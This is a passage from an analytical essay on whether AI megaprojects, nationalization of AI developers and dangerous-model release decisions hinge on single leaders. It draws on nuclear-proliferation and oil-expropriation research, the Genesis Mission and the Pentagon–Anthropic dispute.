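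The odds in the third row come from the models that control for wealth and national capabilities and exclude the smallest economies. They are based on years spent pursuing a bomb rather than on launches, so a ruler who tries and fails for thirty years adds thirty years to the count. The two rows on starting a program avoid this problem because a country is dropped from the data once it starts. In those rows, personalist regimes were two and a half to three times as likely to start a program in any given year.

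That estimate is quite imprecise. The first figure is 2.49, and its standard error gives a plausible range from about 0.9, which would mean no effect, to about 6.7. The data include only seventeen starts in more than sixty years. However, the ratio stays between 2.4 and 3.2 in all eight versions, and in the models of pursuit the result holds when North Korea, Iran, Iraq or Libya is removed. Dictatorships that were not personalist did not differ significantly from democracies.

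Way and Weeks offer two kinds of explanation. One is that personalist rulers meet less resistance. Kim Jong Il, for example, could pay for a nuclear program while large numbers of North Koreans starved. The other is that these rulers want nuclear weapons more. A dictator who fears a coup has reason to keep the army weak, and nuclear weapons protect against foreign enemies without giving generals more power, because scientists build them.

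The second explanation might apply fairly well to AI. A ruler who distrusts officers and officials could want software to do part of their work. The explanation would apply less well to a program for scientific research or economic growth, which does little to protect a ruler from a coup.

### Former rebels

The evidence on nuclear programs also includes a strong finding about individual leaders. Fuhrmann and Horowitz studied 1,322 leaders in office between 1945 and 2000 to see whether those who had once taken part in a rebellion were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. They expected this because people who have fought for control of a state tend to value its independence and distrust allies' promises of protection, and because former rebels are more willing to take risks, an argument also made in the research on war.

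In their main model, a former rebel had nearly a 25 percent chance of pursuing the bomb in a given year, and a similar leader without that past had about a 4 percent chance. Both numbers are high because they describe a leader who has not yet spent a year in office without a bomb program, and the chance falls as such years add up. Across the sample, leaders were pursuing nuclear weapons in only about 3 percent of observations.

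Fuhrmann and Horowitz illustrated the effect with Ukraine in *Rebel With A Bomb* (2015), a summary of their work on the blog Arms Control Wonk. Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union. Its president, Leonid Kuchma, had never been a rebel, and they estimated Ukraine's probability of pursuing nuclear weapons that year at about 9 percent. With a former rebel as president and everything else the same, the estimate was 38 percent.

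The jump looks so large partly because the model multiplies the odds by the same amount, here about six, for every country. Odds of 1 to 10 become roughly 6 to 10, so the probability rises from 9 to 38 percent. For a country with a 0.1 percent chance, the probability rises only to about 0.6 percent. A rebel leader therefore makes a big practical difference only where a program is already a serious possibility.

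These probabilities are also somewhat suspect. For West Germany in 1974, the same approach gives a 28 percent chance under the actual chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, and 76 percent under a hypothetical former rebel. The 28 percent seems much too high, because West Germany had an American security guarantee and never began a program. The direction of the effect is easier to believe than the exact figures.

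The definition of a rebel creates a further difficulty. Fuhrmann and Horowitz include people who resisted foreign occupation, so they count all seven French leaders who held office during France's nuclear weapons program in the 1950s and the six men who took turns as Yugoslavia's head of state between 1982 and 1987. These 13 make up almost a third of the 41 leaders who pursued the bomb, but they inherited or shared just two programs. A Yugoslav leader who held the rotating presidency for one year is very unlikely to have launched a program because he was in the resistance as a young man.

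The finding holds up under several checks for this sort of problem. It holds when Fuhrmann and Horowitz count only the start of a program, include each leader only once, compare each country only with itself over time, or control for personalist regimes. In the model with that last control, rebel experience multiplies the odds of pursuit by about seven and a personalist regime by about three, though the second effect is significant only at the lenient 10 percent level. So the leader's past seems to matter in addition to the institutions. *Is the Pursuit of Nukes Driven by Leaders or Systems?* (Park 2023) summarizes a later study of 1,400 leaders that also links the pursuit of nuclear weapons to leaders' backgrounds, including their military experience and what they studied at college.

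Neither result explains the Manhattan Project. Way and Weeks's data begin after the United States already had the bomb, and Fuhrmann and Horowitz's begin in 1945, years after Roosevelt approved the project. Roosevelt was an elected president and had never been a rebel. Britain and the United States are the only countries in Fuhrmann and Horowitz's data that never had a former rebel in power while they pursued nuclear weapons. The statistics describe the countries that followed, most of them weaker states that feared stronger ones, so they are a rather poor guide to what an American president would do about AI. The finding on rebels also predicts no difference between recent American presidents and Xi Jinping, because none of them took part in a rebellion.

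### Starting is easier than finishing

A personalist ruler who is free to start a program is also free to interfere with it, and can ruin it that way. The political scientist Jacques Hymans argues in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that nuclear programs became much slower after about 1970, mainly because many of the newer ones were in states where rulers interfered with their scientists. Experts do good work when they can set their own technical priorities and admit failures. When a ruler appoints loyal managers, demands results by an anniversary and punishes delay, people in the program send false reports and make rushed choices.

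Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer reached a related conclusion in *Unclear Physics* (2016), a history of the Iraqi and Libyan nuclear programs. Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi had both weakened their own states to protect themselves from rivals, so they lacked the institutions to plan and supervise a large technical project. In Iraq, competing officials could hide setbacks from the leadership. Libya was worse off, with few engineers and barely functioning ministries, and it never assembled much of the equipment it bought.

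Way and Weeks accept that personalist regimes may be inefficient at this, as they expected. But their list of dates shows that programs under personalist rulers are not always slow. The table uses the Singh and Way dates for nine of the programs.

| Country | Personalist ruler at the start | Pursuit began | Weapons acquired | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Yes | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
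| United Kingdom | No | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
| France | No | 1954 | 1960 | 6 |
| China | Yes | 1955 | 1964 | 9 |
| India | No | 1964 | 1988 | 24 |
| Libya | Yes | 1970 | Never | Ended 2003 |
| South Africa | No | 1974 | 1979 | 5 |
| North Korea | Yes | 1980 | 2006 | 26 |
| Iraq | Yes | 1982 | Never | Ended 1995 |

Stalin got his bomb faster than the British got theirs. Way and Weeks describe his Soviet Union as personalist but with a highly developed bureaucracy, and that bureaucracy may be the important difference between it and other personalist regimes. Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer write about rulers who have weakened their own state institutions, and one man can dominate a state without doing that. India is a democracy and took 24 years by this count, although it tested a device in 1974 and for long periods did not treat the program as urgent. The later programs also faced export controls,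 so management cannot explain all of the delay.

An AI program would depend heavily on two scarce resources, chips and people who know how to train large models. A ruler can take chips by decree, but skill is harder to take because much of it is judgment about which experiment to run next and when to abandon a failing one. That skill is of little use if people are afraid to report failures. The experts may also leave the country, or stay and do as little as possible. A badly run national program could be worse for a country's AI than no program, since it would take chips from companies that had been using them well.

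A failing program could still be dangerous to other countries. Foreign governments can see the launch and the construction, but they cannot easily see that the managers are lying to the ruler, so they might start their own program or consider an attack. Iraq never built a nuclear bomb, yet fear of one helped bring about an Israeli air strike and later an invasion.

### A proposal for an American AGI program

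The best-known proposal for an AI megaproject came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. The first of 32 recommendations in its November 2024 annual report was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the commission defined AGI as AI at least equal to humans in every area of thought. The commission also wanted the Pentagon to give the project priority.

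In terms of the five stages, this was only a proposal. The commission has no authority over money, chips or companies, and its recommendation did not say how much to spend. The recommendation went to Congress, where hundreds of people would have to agree, so the commission was not asking any one person to decide. Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners the following February and described a Congress keen to outcompete China and an administration that wanted a light touch on the AI industry, but neither attitude amounts to a decision to launch a program.

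Some people who wanted a large program disliked this version. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, recommended the Apollo program as a model instead. The Manhattan Project was secret, military and aimed at a single device. They expect AGI to be useful in countless fields, and the country that applies it most widely to gain the most. They also argue that a secret program would make the public suspicious and provoke a race with China, which is very good at building power plants and other infrastructure quickly.

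The choice of model for the project affects how much depends on the leader. Officials running a public, civilian program have to defend its budget every year, and critics know what the program is doing. John F. Kennedy could set the goal of a Moon landing, but Congress had to keep paying for it under two later presidents. The kind of program Chessen and Martell want would involve many decisions, and a reckless president would find it harder to push through.

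### Whether China has such a program

The commission's argument depended on China also racing to build AGI. China does have a national AI policy. In 2017 its State Council, the country's cabinet, set the goal of making China the world's leading center of AI innovation by 2030. The main targets of the more detailed "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 concern how widely companies, public services and ordinary people use AI. Neither document orders a crash program to build AGI.

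Chinese AI does not seem to be organized like a Manhattan Project either. Several companies compete to build the strongest models. One of them, DeepSeek, grew out of a hedge fund, and its founder has described AGI as the company's goal. The state supports research institutes with similar ambitions, such as the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and subsidizes chips and data centers. But as far as outsiders can tell, it has not put the companies' researchers and computers under one director.

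A secret program is possible, as the Manhattan Project showed, but large programs leave traces. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing and concluded that they were working on a bomb. China's leading AI developers still publish papers and release models that anyone can download, which the staff of a secret state project would be unlikely to do. This evidence suggests that China is developing AI incrementally, with a great deal of state support. Xi may be able to order a more concentrated effort, and few people could stop him under his increasingly personal rule. That ability is a reason to watch for a launch, though it isn't evidence that one has happened.

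### The Genesis Mission

On November 24, 2025, Donald Trump signed the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), which called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project. The order assigned the Department of Energy, whose laboratories descend from that project, to build a shared AI platform for science. It told the department to list at least 20 scientific challenges within 60 days and try to demonstrate the platform on one of them within 270 days.

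The order's content is modest, although its date and single signature make it look like a single decision. It aims to apply AI to fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, and it never mentions AGI. It gives the government no power to take chips or staff from AI companies, and in seven places it makes the work depend on money from Congress.

The sums grew in 2026. In July the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) described commitments of research awards, data and facilities from more than 15 agencies. It also said that the data and computing power needed for this kind of science "already exist" in the Energy Department's laboratories and elsewhere in government. According to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026), the first year produced 297 research projects at 369 institutions and a new supercomputer called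 Lux, and partners in the mission's consortium supplied $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing. By then the department was using "Super Intelligence" in place of the order's term, artificial intelligence, although the projects included software for simulating the electric grid and help with licensing nuclear plants.

It was less clear how much of the money was new. On the day of the $5 billion summit, the White House's senior science adviser told lawmakers that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). In November the mission's director, Darío Gil, disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). He had also been asking Congress for more money for months (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission,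 Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*), which Roosevelt's managers never had to do in public.

The House used its power over spending to oppose Trump's plan to reorganize the Energy Department's research around AI, though it was willing to pay for AI in science. In his 2027 budget request, Trump proposed moving $1.2 billion from the department's Office of Science to a separate office called AIQ. The House Science Committee notes that the House spending bill gave AIQ nothing and gave the Office of Science $1.39 billion more than Trump had requested. The House Appropriations Committee lists Genesis among what this money should support.

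Genesis was therefore mostly a common name for existing laboratories, data and computers, though it also paid for new projects and quickly brought a supercomputer into use. A later president could cancel the order quickly and lose little. Trump's appetite for risk hardly mattered, because a program of this kind puts little at risk. The research on bold and cautious leaders would have become relevant only if his advisers had offered him a very different program.

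### What concentration could add

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimated for the research group Epoch AI what that different program might achieve. They imagined the US government starting a project that pools private companies' computing resources and spends as large a share of national income as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak. The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4 percent, which would be about $122 billion a year today, and Apollo at 0.8 percent, or $244 billion. The entire $5 billion for Genesis is about 4 percent of $122 billion.

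In their first calculation, they assume a budget of $244 billion a year for three years, with a fifth spent on things other than hardware, and chips whose performance per dollar improves by 30 percent a year. If the project ran all those chips at 40 percent of their top speed for 100 days, it could train a model with about 1.2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations. Their second calculation adds up the chips that American companies would own anyway if Nvidia's sales kept growing, without considering the government's budget. The total is equivalent to 27 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ operations.

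Berg and Ho estimated that a state project could train a model using 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, some 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4 and about two years ahead of the trend. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. They thought the government could supply it, partly through the Defense Production Act, which lets a president give priority to urgent national projects, much as the Army's priority rating did in 1942.

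The second calculation is more relevant to the question of who decides. Private investors were already on course to buy roughly as much hardware as an Apollo-sized budget would, so the government's money would add less than one might expect. The government would contribute mainly by putting the chips to work on one model. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling the chips would by itself multiply the largest project's computing power by four or five and bring progress forward by about a year.

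They list several reasons for doubt. A war over Taiwan might prompt such a project, but it would also cut off the supply of the most advanced chips. Developers need to run many smaller experiments before a very large training run, and these take time however many chips are available. The estimate measures computing power, which is only one of the things that make a model capable. It also assumes competent management, which Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer found lacking in several nuclear programs. No such project had begun by late 2026, so the schedule in the first calculation has also slipped.

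Even so, the estimate shows that a president's choice would matter for pooling hardware that companies already own. In 1942 the government had to build nearly everything, and Roosevelt's approval released the money, land and labor. In AI, companies have already built most of what a national program would need, and they are using it. Partners supplied Genesis with $2.5 billion in tools and computing, while Berg and Ho estimate that the United States had about $99 billion of AI hardware in mid-2025. An order to pool the rest would be a single decision on the scale of Roosevelt's, and the president would have to impose it on owners who might refuse.

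## Nationalizing an AI developer

Nationalization transfers a private company, or control over it, to the state. An American president who wanted to pool the AI chips that companies already own, or to take over one developer's models and staff, would have to nationalize something, at least temporarily, if the owners refused to cooperate. The form of nationalization determines whether this would be a single decision and whether the president could make it alone.

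### Four kinds of control

In a full seizure, the state takes a company's buildings, computers and model weights and puts its own people in charge. Under compelled production, the owners keep the company, but the state orders them to make or deliver something. The state can also take an equity stake, which can range from a few percent without a vote to a majority. It can also gain control through contracts, by being such an important customer that the company accepts its conditions.

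| Form | Can a US president order it alone? | Can China's leader order it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Full seizure | Only under a few narrow laws; otherwise Congress must authorize it | In practice, yes |
| Compelled production | Largely yes, under the Defense Production Act | In practice, yes |
| Equity stake | Only if the company agrees and Congress has already provided the money | In practice, yes |
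| Control through contracts | Yes, as a buyer, but the company may refuse | Yes, and refusing is more dangerous |

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president put government orders ahead of others. Cecire (2025), in *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, calls it one of the government's most important tools for mobilizing the civilian economy and traces its use from the Cold War to the COVID-19 pandemic. Equity stakes need more cooperation. In August 2025 Donald Trump acquired about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for the government, with Intel's agreement and $8.9 billion from programs that Congress had already funded.

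China's constitution allows the state to take private property in the public interest with compensation, and a 2010 law on defense mobilization lets it requisition civilian property. Formally, the legislature or the cabinet would act, but Xi Jinping leads the party that controls both. Chinese officials have often found a small stake in a company sufficient. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of a subsidiary of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and gained the right to name one of the subsidiary's three directors.

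### Truman and the steel mills

On April 8, 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The steelworkers' union was about to strike, and Truman believed a stoppage would leave American soldiers short of weapons. Unlike the bombing of Hiroshima, this was plainly his decision, because the mills would have stayed in private hands if he had done nothing. He could instead have asked a court to postpone the strike for 80 days under the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947. But he disliked that law, which Congress had passed over his veto, and the union had already put off the strike for more than three months at his request.

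Little changed inside the mills. The company presidents stayed on as managers for the government, and the workers kept making steel. The companies sued, and on June 2, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had no power to seize the mills. He returned the mills immediately, and the workers went on strike for 53 days.

Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has had the most influence since. Jackson thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorized the action, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when the president acted against Congress's wishes. Truman was in the weakest position, because Congress had considered giving presidents this kind of seizure power in 1947 and decided against it. Woodrow Wilson had been in the strongest position when he took over the railroads in December 1917, because he relied on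 a law passed the year before. The government ran the railroads for 26 months.

Truman seized the steel mills because he was willing to take a legal risk, and the seizure lasted only 55 days because the Court ruled against him. A president who seized an AI developer without Congress might lose in court just as quickly, but an AI developer would be much harder to give back than a steel mill. In eight weeks officials could copy a model's weights and learn how the company trains its models, and a court could not erase what they had learned. The company might also have lost many of its researchers by the time it was returned.

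### What oil companies can tell us

Governments have seized oil companies far more often than technology companies, so most of the good statistical evidence is about oil. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011), in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, studied nationalizations around the world between 1960 and 2006. An earlier version, which they summarized on the economics site VoxEU, covered the 73 seizures of foreign-owned oil producers up to 2002, or fewer than two a year worldwide.

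Governments were more likely to nationalize oil companies when the oil price was above its long-term trend and when political institutions were weak. The finding on institutions held whether they were measured by constraints on the head of government or by the level of democracy. A given country was also more likely to nationalize in periods when its institutions were weaker, so the finding doesn't just reflect permanent differences between countries such as Norway and Libya.

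It is less obvious why a government would seize a company rather than tax it more heavily. Private oil companies usually run oil fields better than governments do, so a government should do best by leaving them in charge and collecting more when prices rise. But nobody can make the government keep to such a deal, because it is both a party to the contract and the one that enforces it. The company's only protections are domestic checks on the government and the government's interest in future revenue.

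Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez (2022), in *I'll pay you later*, express this as an inequality. After canceling a term that appears on both sides, a government keeps its agreement as long as

δV ≥ (1 − C) × (r − T).

Here V is what the government expects to gain from the company in future, and δ reduces V because the government has to wait for it. On the other side, r is the company's profit this year, T is the payment it has agreed to make to the government, and C is the chance that courts or other institutions would uphold the agreement. Under the model's assumptions, a company never invests in the country again once the government has broken its word, so a government that seizes the profit loses V.

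Suppose, with invented numbers, that δV is 60, r − T is 100 and C, the chance that institutions stop a seizure, is 0.5. Seizing is worth 50 on average, which is less than δV, so the government leaves the company alone. If a price boom doubles r − T to 200, seizing is worth 100 and the government does it. Stronger courts could still prevent this, because with C at 0.8 the same seizure is worth only 40. A ruler who fears losing office within a year cares much less about future revenue. If that cuts δV to 30, the ruler would seize the company even with r − T at 100 and C at 0.5.

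Nothing in this inequality represents the leader's risk appetite. The government compares average gains, much as a risk-neutral person would. The statistical work doesn't measure risk appetite either. It uses the oil price to measure the value of what the government could seize, and measures of institutions to show how weakly others constrain the leader. These data therefore can't show whether bold leaders nationalize more often, though they may well do so.

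For AI, the price effect is perhaps the more worrying of the two. If a developer's models become valuable enough, a government that has respected private property for decades could decide to seize the developer, even with no change of leader or constitution. American courts make C high in ordinary times, but in a war or national emergency, Congress might remove that protection by authorizing a seizure.

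Seizures were rare, though, even at their peak. Paltseva and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that governments expropriated fewer than 5 percent of foreign-owned firms in developing countries between 1960 and 1976. Before about 1970, the threat of foreign force helped deter them. After Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, nationalized the British-run oil industry, Britain and the United States backed the coup that removed him in 1953.

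Oil companies in countries with weak institutions later protected themselves by delaying investment, production and tax payments about two years, which gave the government more to lose by driving the companies away. Paltseva and colleagues estimate that this delay lowers an oil project's value by about 8 percent. AI developers who feared a takeover might do something similar, for example by building data centers abroad or keeping their best models off government networks.

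Oil nationalizations also seem to spread. Mahdavi (2014) argues that a government risks much less by seizing an industry as more of its neighbors and peers do the same, presumably because foreign companies and their governments find it harder to punish them all. If China or the United States took over an AI developer, the next takeover could be easier to defend.

### Personal rule matters less here

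Only weak evidence suggests that personalist dictatorships seize more companies than other governments do, which is surprising given the findings on war and nuclear weapons.

Wilson and Wright (2015), in *Autocratic Legislatures and Expropriation Risk*, studied oil nationalization only in dictatorships. Legislatures were associated with a lower risk of nationalization in non-personalist dictatorships but a higher risk in personalist ones. A legislature evidently protects companies only if it can resist the ruler. It is harder to explain why a powerless one would increase the risk. Perhaps some personalist rulers create a legislature while they are redistributing property to their supporters.

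Wilson and Wright were partly replying to *Unbundling the Relationship between Authoritarian Legislatures and Political Risk* (Jensen, Malesky and Weymouth, 2014), which questioned whether such legislatures reduce the risk of expropriation at all. They also reanalyzed its data. According to their supplementary material, it had 51 observations, of which 55 percent were personalist and 78 percent had a legislature. Dividing so few cases by both regime type and legislature leaves only a handful in some groups, so Wilson and Wright's larger analysis of oil is better evidence.

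*Personalist Property* (2023), an unfinished draft, tests the effect of personal rule more directly. It covers major expropriations of foreign investors in all industries, in dictatorships from 1950 to 2010. Greater personalism did not make expropriation more or less likely, and the estimated effect of a typical difference in personalism was within two percentage points of zero. Since expropriations are rare, even two points could matter, so the draft is stronger evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one.

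The draft suggests that a secure personalist ruler has reasons to leave investors alone. Such a ruler can take a private share of their profits and expects to collect it for many years. In the inequality above, personal rule lowers C but may raise δV.

The draft examines 86 occasions when a dictator died or left office because of illness or an accident, since the timing of such events has little to do with politics or the economy. In the following years, the risk of expropriation rose only if the departing leader had been personalist. The main estimates of the increase range from 10.8 to 15.6 percent. The method suggests that these are percentage points, which would make the increase very large, so it is better to wait for a finished version before relying on them. New rulers need to reward supporters quickly, and investors may lose their protectors. After Heydar Aliyev died in Azerbaijan,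 his successor's government purged the politician Farhad Aliyev (no relation) and took over a joint venture belonging to Farhad's brother, including a Canadian company's share.

If this pattern applied to China, the risk to private AI developers might be greater in the years after Xi than under him. But this inference is weak, because the draft is about foreign investors and most leading AI developers are domestic companies in the United States or China. A government that seized one could not present the seizure as taking back national wealth from foreigners.

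### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government threatened to use compulsory powers against Anthropic, the AI developer that makes the Claude models. Anthropic already worked with the military. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), described it as the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. But its contract prohibited the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans.

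In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept. According to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), officials threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act so that the military could use Claude anyway. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that the military can't do without it.

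It was unclear whether the act would have worked. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, argued that the answer depended on exactly what the government demanded, and that the law's ambiguities helped both sides. Telling a company to fill a military order first is a normal use of the act. Telling it to drop its terms of use is less normal, and telling it to train a different model would go further. Senator Elizabeth Warren opposed using the act, saying that Congress had not passed it so that Trump and Hegseth could extort American companies (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism*, 2026).

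Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day the administration apparently gave up on the Defense Production Act, according to Lawfare, a legal affairs site, and chose the supply-chain designation instead. Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3. On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion. Trump also banned Anthropic's products across the government, and Hegseth told military contractors not to do any business with the company.

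Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, along with Trump's ban and the order to contractors. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she found Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation." Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the government may reject a seller's terms but may not use its other powers to punish the seller for offering them.

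On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority thought it reasonable for Hegseth to worry that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expected the full court to agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

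The government wanted control over how the military could use Claude, and when it failed to get that, it pushed the company away rather than nationalizing it. Hegseth's choice was still close to a single decision, because he made it on known dates and could have quietly bought from another company. It required little boldness, though, since the government had other suppliers, while Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. The case reveals more about the limits on American leaders than about their temperaments. Those limits worked more slowly and less clearly than in 1952, when the Supreme Court took eight weeks to settle the steel seizure. Nearly nine months after Hegseth's deadline, it was still uncertain which of his measures against Anthropic would survive.

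### A public share

In June 2026 Trump spoke about the government taking equity stakes in AI companies, and the press reported that OpenAI had proposed a 5 percent public stake. Intel's case shows that a president can arrange such a stake quickly when the company is willing.

A stake of that size would give a government money but very little control. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025, which made 5 percent worth $25 billion. But a nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and a government with 5 percent of the shares could not outvote the other shareholders. To choose the management or stop a project, it would need special rights like those Chinese state investors have obtained with stakes of 1 percent.

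Supporters of public ownership usually begin by arguing that if AI replaces a lot of human work, income will move from wages to the owners of AI companies, and a public share would return some of it to everyone else. Public owners might also accept lower profits for the sake of safety. Officials with seats on the board would learn about dangerous capabilities earlier than they would from outside. Norway owns two thirds of its main oil company, Equinor, which few people consider badly run.

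Opponents reply that a government can raise the money through taxes, which would apply to every AI company and not just the ones it owns. Owning shares also gives a government a reason to regulate the company less strictly than it should. It might delay a safety rule that would lower the share price, or give its own company contracts that a competitor deserved. The most serious objection is that a leader who controlled the army, the police and the most capable AI systems would need the cooperation of far fewer people to hold power than any previous ruler did.

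The strength of that last objection depends on the regime. Voters and parliament in Norway can punish ministers who misuse a state company, but nobody can do so in a personalist regime, where state ownership also removes one of the few groups outside the government with its own resources. For the United States, a small stake without voting rights seems fairly harmless but adds little that a tax would not. A controlling stake would matter much more, and the case for it depends on trusting future presidents as well as the current one.

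### Does gradual control avoid the decision?

Some researchers doubt that the US government will take over an AI developer outright. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, an AI policy research group, argued in 2024 that the government was more likely to gain control of AI companies through *soft nationalization*, a gradual build-up of contracts, orders, rules and equity stakes. If they are right, officials will make hundreds of small decisions instead of a president making a single large one, and findings about leaders will be of little use.

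Much of what has happened since fits this description. Developers have signed military contracts and put models on classified networks, the government has bought shares in a chipmaker, and AI companies are working with the national laboratories through the Genesis Mission. Each step was modest, and the companies usually agreed.

The statistics on expropriation can't show whether such steps amount to a takeover. *Personalist Property* deliberately leaves out gradual policy changes against investors because they are hard to define. It counts only cases where a government forced the owner to give up an asset. The draft also notes that gradual measures are more often regulation in democracies with strong legal systems, where one would expect soft nationalization of AI.

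Individual cases suggest that gradual pressure often ends in a recognizable decision. In 2006 a Russian environmental agency threatened to withdraw the license for Sakhalin-2, an oil and gas project led by Royal Dutch Shell. That December, Shell sold a controlling stake to Gazprom, the state gas company. Shell's control ended with that one sale, which the Russian government could have decided not to pursue, though the events could also be described as regulation followed by a commercial sale.

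The Anthropic dispute developed in a similar way. The Pentagon had been adding conditions to contracts, which is how soft nationalization is expected to proceed. The process stayed gradual only as long as the company agreed. Once Anthropic refused, Hegseth had to choose between backing down, buying elsewhere and using some kind of force, all within a three-day deadline he had set himself. So a gradual process can contain a single decision that arises only if someone refuses.

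Amodei's refusal of the new terms was also a decision, and another chief executive in his position might have accepted them. No dataset covers the backgrounds and risk appetites of AI executives as *Why Leaders Fight* covers those of world leaders, so there is no way to tell how much his temperament mattered. If every executive gave way, control could pass to the state without a decisive moment.

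That outcome would resemble the cautious leader's 20 linked steps in the earlier worked example. A clause in one contract hardly matters, but after several years a company may earn much of its revenue from the government, employ people with security clearances and run its best models in government facilities. A full seizure would then be easier to carry out than at the start, and harder for the company to resist. Soft nationalization may therefore delay the decision and make it easier, without removing the need for it.

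### What a seizure would fail to capture

A government that seizes an oil field keeps the oil even if the engineers leave. A government that seized an AI developer could take the weights of existing models and run them on the company's computers, perhaps for years. It would also get the code, the data and the records of past experiments. But to build the next model it would need the staff, whose skill is as hard to take by decree here as in a national program.

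American law gives the government little power over an AI developer's researchers. The Defense Production Act excludes employment contracts, and the Thirteenth Amendment prohibits forced labor except as punishment for a crime. The government could draft researchers in a war, but it couldn't make them work with enthusiasm.

OpenAI's board faced this problem in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. The board had full legal authority over the company but could not make its decision last, because the staff could take most of the company's value with them.

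Even oil companies depend partly on skilled people. After a strike at Venezuela's state oil company in 2002 and 2003, Hugo Chávez fired about 18,000 employees, including many of its engineers and managers. Some went to work for oil companies in Colombia and Canada. By most outside estimates, Venezuelan production never fully returned to its earlier level.

In the inequality for oil companies, the government's temptation was (1 − C) × (r − T), which assumes that it can capture the whole profit if nobody stops it. If an AI developer's staff leave and the government can capture only a quarter of the profit, a temptation of 100 falls to 25. This ought to discourage a well-informed leader from nationalizing, whether bold or cautious. The information channel is a concern here, because the leader may never hear that the staff intend to resign.

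Researchers might stay and work for the state if they saw an emergency comparable to the one that led thousands of scientists to join the Manhattan Project, who feared Germany. Their choice would also depend on where else they could work. If a president seized only one developer, its competitors would hire the staff within days, but if the president seized all of them, people who wanted to continue this work would have to emigrate. China can make emigration harder. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid traveling to the United States.

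This protection would weaken if AI models took over most of the research. A government that seized the company would then get those models along with the computers, so mass resignations would be a smaller threat. The company would also be more valuable than before, so the incentive to seize it would be strongest at about the time when its employees were least able to prevent it.

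## Releasing a system known to be dangerous

As long as AI developers remain in private hands, a company executive rather than a head of government usually decides whether to release a model. The choice can still resemble a decision to go to war. The developer may know from its own tests that the model could help someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon, and the public gets the model only if somebody at the company approves.

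### How a threshold creates a decision

AI capability rises gradually, so there is no particular point at which developers have to ask whether a model has become too dangerous. They try to create one by setting a *capability threshold*, which is a predetermined level of dangerous ability at which they must decide whether and how anyone may use the model. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

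The process usually begins with tests, such as asking the model to find flaws in real software. Staff then judge whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, the company needs stronger safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and better protection against theft of the model's weights. Finally, someone with authority decides whether the safeguards are good enough to release the model.

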